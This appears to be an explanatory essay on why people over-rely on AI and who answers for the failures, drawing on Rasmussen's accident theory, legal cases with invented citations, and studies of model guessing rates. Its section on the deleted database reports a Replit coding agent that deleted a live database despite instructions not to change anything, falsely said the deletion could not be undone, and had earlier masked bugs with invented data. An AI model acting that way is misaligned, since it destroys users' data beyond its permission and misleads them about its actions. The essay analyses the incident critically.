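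Unusually, this study follows workplaces over time. But it compares different patients before and after, and has no group of centres that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Other measures did not fall with the main one. Doctors found cancer in 0.8% of the earlier examinations and 1.2% of the later ones, although those are only six and eight cases. The study compared examinations done without AI, so the result is a serious warning about skill but not direct evidence of overreliance.

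Programming is a similar case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes research that found AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without significant efficiency gains on average. Programmers need these skills to find silent defects.

AI can also let people do things they could not do before. *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 64 junior eye doctors had two weeks to build a program that recognises cataracts. Of those with ChatGPT, 87.5% finished, compared with 25% of those without it. Anyone who tries to discourage reliance on AI has to consider such successes too.

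### Some tools hide their limits more than others

How much a user can learn from experience depends on what the tool does when a question is beyond its knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, uses the test to calculate how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

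The rates differ greatly between models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% each for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose two tools can each correctly answer 58 questions out of 100. On the other 42, the first gives about two wrong answers (4%) and replies "I don't know" about 40 times. The second gives about 25 wrong answers (59%) and replies "I don't know" about 17 times. The first tool's user is constantly reminded of its limits, which is somewhat annoying. The second tool's user gets fewer warnings and has to find the wrong answers among the right ones. However careful that user is, the second tool is a less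 kind environment in Rasmussen's sense. Real tools will be wrong much less often on everyday questions than on a test designed to find the gaps in their knowledge.

A new version can also change the behaviour a user has learned to expect, sometimes for the better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate rose from Argon to Carbon. Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly, but because it guessed at a higher rate, it also gave about twice as many wrong answers, roughly five per 100 questions instead of two. Someone who had learned from Argon to treat an answer as a sign of knowledge would be relying on a weaker sign, even though the tool had improved overall. The test measures only the models, so it doesn't show whether users notice such changes and adjust their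 checking.

### Motivation, training and trust

Some people may rely too much on AI simply because they can't be bothered to check its work. This explanation is simpler than Rasmussen's, but his diagram already includes effort as one of its pressures, and effort depends on the job as well as the person. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed blamed a lack of discipline rather than a lack of awareness, and another admitted to accepting lower quality when in a rush. Interviewees also said that they looked harder at important work, so motivation clearly matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on the engineering around AI models, objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait", and cites research in which overreliance changed with how much effort checking took and how much people gained from it.

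Careful people may also rely too much on AI because they understand it poorly. In the Pakistani trial, the AI's errors lowered doctors' scores even though the doctors had been trained, which suggests that poor understanding isn't the whole explanation. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have helped somewhat, and most users have had none. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that generative AI falls outside the conditions in which earlier automation was studied, and that we don't yet know whether the old findings persist, intensify or change. This is also a problem for Rasmussen's account, because he developed it by studying people who knew their industrial plants well.

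Finally, people may differ in how much they trust machines. *The Cognitive Impact* (2025) summarises a 2025 survey of knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey measured people once and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show which came first. High trust might be a stable trait, or it might develop over 40 weeks without visible harm. Trust can also fall quickly. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of risks across several fields, describes users who reject an accurate AI system after seeing it fail once, which Parasuraman and Riley would have called disuse. This is easier to explain if people learn from the few failures they can see than if their level of trust is fixed.

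To tell whether people rely too much on AI because they are trusting by nature or because they learn to check less, researchers would have to follow the same users from their first week with a tool, plant known errors at random and record the share that users caught each month. If trust is a stable trait, trusting users should check little from the beginning. If Rasmussen's account is right, most people should check at first and then check less after each run of successes, with the steepest decline where checking takes the most effort.

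## Who should answer for a failure with AI, and what should change?

The cause people assign to an accident depends on where they stop looking. Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator could always go back another step. In his 1990 paper for the Royal Society, Rasmussen wrote that investigators follow a stop rule, which is usually unstated. They stop when the information runs out, when they reach an abnormal event familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they find something with a known cure.

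### What caused the lorry accident?

The lorry driver lost control of an overloaded replacement lorry with faulty brakes on a steep detour. Someone who only wants to explain the crash may stop at the brakes, because bad brakes are a familiar cause of crashes. Someone who wants to assign blame looks for a person who did something wrong and could have avoided it, and will probably stop at the driver, who accepted the lorry. Someone who wants to prevent the next crash has to keep looking until they find a decision they can change.

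Leplat and Rasmussen listed improvements including an overload alarm, new rules for allocating replacement lorries, a reorganised maintenance department and seat belts. They would also examine driving schedules, pay and supervision to prevent overloading. They expected little from asking people to "try harder". A practised driver doesn't consciously judge whether the load is too heavy for the slope, so advice about that judgement cannot improve it. Their general rule was to find someone in the organisation who does think about the matter, such as whoever allocates the lorries, and change that person's decision.

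Rasmussen also asked who had the "power of control". We do not usually blame people for what they do during an epileptic fit or when someone physically forces them. He wondered whether the habits people acquire in normal work should also lessen the blame. Planners and managers shape those habits and may have had more power of control than the operator. But their decisions looked normal at the time, so an investigator looking for abnormal events overlooks them.

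Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, give further reasons why investigations stop at the front line. Operators work under written rules, so their actions are easy to compare with what they should have done. A manager who can't afford more staff seems only to be making an ordinary trade-off. Blaming the last person involved is also cheap and lets the organisation carry on as before. Read and colleagues object that methods for analysing human error almost always focus on operators, although people make mistakes at every level, and that the usual result is more retraining and more rules. They still see some use in the concept of human error, since calling an act an error rather than a violation may reduce unjust blame.

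### Five cases that did not exist

The High Court's judgment in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) shows that a search for causes can go back only as far as the available information allows. A man had sued a London council for not giving him temporary housing, and his barrister's written argument cited five cases that do not exist. The barrister denied using AI for legal research, but later said that AI summaries in search results might have played a part. The court concluded that she had either deliberately invented the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it. It could not tell which, partly because she had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice.

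Conditions around the barrister, who was in the last stage of training, also contributed to the failure. The barrister described an extremely busy practice where nobody checked written work, though the barrister's chambers disputed the claim of poor supervision. The law centre that had hired the barrister was a charity with little money, few staff and many cases. It did not check its barristers' citations because its staff had never imagined that one of them would cite cases that did not exist. If an AI summary was the source, the tool's design contributed too, because an invented citation looks exactly like a real one. One of the five had a genuine reference number, but a search of the National Archives' free website would have shown that it belonged to a case about a charity's business rates.

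The council's solicitor looked for the five cases and wrote on 4 February 2025 that they could not be found, then two weeks later that they did not exist. The hearing was on 3 April, so the barrister and the law centre had almost two months to withdraw them. Instead, the law centre sent a reply, drafted by the barrister, that called the errors "cosmetic". Rasmussen's account explains fairly well how false citations could get into the document, but it explains this reply much less well, because by then the mistake was visible and easy to correct, as he wanted mistakes to be in a kind environment.

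The barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000. The High Court referred the barrister and the supervising solicitor to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because a case against the barrister alone could not examine the people who had trained and supervised the barrister and allocated the work. The court also cleared the law centre's paralegal of fault. The reply had appeared to be the paralegal's own until confidential emails and notes were released, and without them the paralegal could have been wrongly blamed.

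The court told individual lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources. It told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures", and warned that judges in future cases would ask whether they had. Regulators had already issued plenty of guidance, but the court said this was not enough. It asked nothing of the tools' makers, which were not parties to the case.

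In a second case, which the court heard at the same time, more people could have caught the error. A client used AI tools, among other sources, to find citations for a claim worth £89.4 million, and the solicitor put them before the court without checking. A barrister who saw the documents did not point out the fakes either. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the fakes was attributed to the judge dealing with the claim, who was well placed to recognise it, so in Rasmussen's terms the environment was unusually kind.

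### Are invented citations becoming rarer?

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 2,334 cases worldwide in which AI had produced false material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

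If he is right, this is encouraging for Rasmussen's approach, because changing the tool helped where urging lawyers to take care had not. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, had noted that the problem persisted despite court orders, formal opinions and ethics courses. But lawyers may also have learned from colleagues' public embarrassment, and more cases from recent months may still turn up. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes mistakes that range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client, and looking up a reference number won't reveal a bad argument.

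Telling people to check still fails in organisations that take checking seriously. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes a prosecutor's written reasons for continuing a case against a boy for something he had allegedly done at 11. The reasons relied on a ruling that does not exist, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue. The boy's lawyers found the error only after the Crown Prosecution Service disclosed the document, more than five months after the prosecutor wrote it. In October 2026, the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome.

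According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* ("A precedent that does not exist") in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес (2026), the service already required a human to check AI output. After the incident, its second known one of the year, the service carried out an internal review and reminded staff to cite cases only from reliable legal sources. A reminder takes little effort and may help for a while, but it is the same remedy that had just failed.

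Some courts now look beyond the lawyer who made the error. Charlotin lists a federal ruling in Maine from May 2026 that required procedures from the law firm as well as further education for the lawyer. But most of the people in his database represent themselves, so they have no firm. One of them, in a tax case that the High Court cited in *Ayinde*, had not known that judgments were free to read online, and a warning to verify is of little use to someone who doesn't know where to look.

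The database could also support the analysis that Leplat and Rasmussen wanted. They proposed comparing many similar accidents to find changes that would help repeatedly and discard those that suit only one case. The entries record who used AI, which tool they used, what false material it produced and how the court responded. An analyst would also need to know about deadlines, supervision and how the office normally checks its work, but court rulings seldom describe these in as much detail as *Ayinde* does.

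### The deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin, who described the incident on X as it unfolded, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin got the data back with the restore function, despite messages from the agent that the deletion could not be undone.

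Being able to undo a failure therefore helps little if the user doesn't know it can be undone. Someone more trusting than Lemkin might have believed the agent and started again from scratch. He also reported that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data, so he could not rely on its output to reveal its mistakes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced several changes and pointed to the existing backups. The table shows whether each of these measures makes an error visible, makes it reversible, or confines it to where it does little harm.

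| Measure | What it does to an error |
|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Confines it, since the agent works on a copy that customers do not depend on |
| A staging environment, where changes run before release | Makes it visible before it reaches customers, provided that somebody looks |
| One-click restore from backups | Makes it reversible, apart from work done since the last backup |
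| A mode for planning and discussion only | Confines it, since the agent cannot alter the program |
| A compulsory search of Replit's documentation | May make it rarer, but does none of the three directly |

Separating the databases is the best of these because it works even if both the agent and the user make a mistake. Lemkin's main safeguard was an instruction in capital letters, and telling an agent not to touch anything is much like telling a lorry driver to try harder. Only Replit could separate the databases for all its customers, so it had far more power of control than Lemkin.

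Good design can remove some errors almost completely. Read and colleagues recount how Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist with the US Army Air Force, studied B-17 bombers whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The switches were identical and next to each other. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared. An AI agent can make a similar mistake when a live database is as easy to change as a test copy.

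### What is wrong with "always verify"?

People cannot follow the rule "always verify" literally for everything an AI tool produces, so they have to decide what to check and how thoroughly. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes the double bind this creates. People get blamed for being inflexible if they stick to a procedure that no longer fits, or for breaking the rules if they adapt it badly. More pressure to comply does not remove the problem and can make it worse, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt.

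His example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998 after the crew noticed smoke. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early, but the captain insisted on working through the checklists. All 229 people on board died. A rapid descent might also have failed, and the crew could not know how bad the fire was.

The second High Court case involved 45 citations. Suppose it takes one minute to look up whether a case exists and 20 minutes to read it properly. A lawyer could do all the lookups in 45 minutes, but reading every case would take 15 hours. Someone who reads the cases in order may run out of time before reaching the one that matters, and someone who skips the familiar-looking ones may skip a fake. The double bind is therefore a real problem for reading, but only a weak one for lookups, which are quick and almost always worth doing. Software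 can do much of the lookup work, and Hicks describes free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records.

Dekker recommends finding out why practice differs from the procedure and helping people adapt better. He cites an airline idea called controlled shedding, in which pilots learn which tasks to drop first when they are too busy. A law firm could similarly decide that nobody may skip the lookup, and that lawyers who are short of time should read the cases the argument depends on.

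Experiments suggest that interfaces can make people more careful with AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people wait for an AI's suggestion, ask for it, or decide for themselves before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a serious drawback for a product that has to compete for users.

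Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. Participants answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Depending on the group, the advice carried a disclaimer, highlighted what was uncertain, or gave reasoning without stating the answer. These measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which includes accepting good advice as well as refusing bad advice. In some situations people became more confident after relying wrongly. A disclaimer is close to a printed "always verify", and making people more suspicious in general helps little if they also reject correct answers.

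Both experiments were too short to show whether people would get used to a forced pause and click through it, as they seem to do with other checks. Each pause also takes effort, so a manager under pressure to save money has a reason to turn the pauses off.

Erik Hollnagel and Dekker are more pessimistic about remedies in general. They argue that training, procedures, design and automation can each worsen the problem they were meant to solve. For example, when hospitals introduced new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery, anaesthetic teams had to invent an elaborate routine to set up the screen before each operation. Designers tend to plan for a "Worker-as-Imagined", who obeys the rules but is creative when necessary. The prosecutor who checks every search result may be such an imaginary worker. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking real workers what gets in their way, including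 "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do". That is good advice, but their examples do not show how often remedies backfire, and at least one remedy, Chapanis's rubber wheel, did not.

### Does explaining a failure excuse it?

A person may still have to answer for a failure that has causes further back. Read and colleagues write that accidents cannot be attributed to the behaviour of one component, such as a human error, and a reckless person could easily use that claim as an excuse. The barrister can point to the chambers, the chambers to the workload and the law centre to its funding. But many lawyers are overworked, and few of them cite cases that do not exist. The first judge in *Ayinde* found that the barrister had not cared whether the cases existed.

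Explaining a failure with AI should be kept separate from judging who is responsible for it. An explanation identifies the conditions that made the failure likely and that someone could change. A judgement about responsibility depends on what the person knew, what they could reasonably have done and what they owed to others. The same fact can carry different weight in each. Poor access to legal databases may help to explain why a lawyer relied on an internet search, but the High Court treated it as marginal mitigation at most, because free sources were available. Keeping the two separate lets a firm fix its procedures without deciding that its lawyer was blameless. It also lets a regulator discipline the lawyer without assuming that this will prevent the next case.

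Judging also goes wrong when it stops at the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over the technology. The idea does not fit the barrister in *Ayinde* very well, since the barrister chose the sources and could have checked them in minutes. It would have fitted Lemkin much better if Replit had blamed him for how he worded his instructions.

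Courts can take account of how much control a person had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented legal authorities, but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

Rasmussen's account is least useful when people get exactly what they wanted. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement, to achieve the highest sentence. The officer had no hidden mistake to notice. Someone who uses AI for fraud is an even clearer case, because making errors easier to see and undo would only help them do it better. Restricting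 what a tool can do and making its use visible to others may still limit the harm, but these measures are meant to stop the user rather than help them learn.
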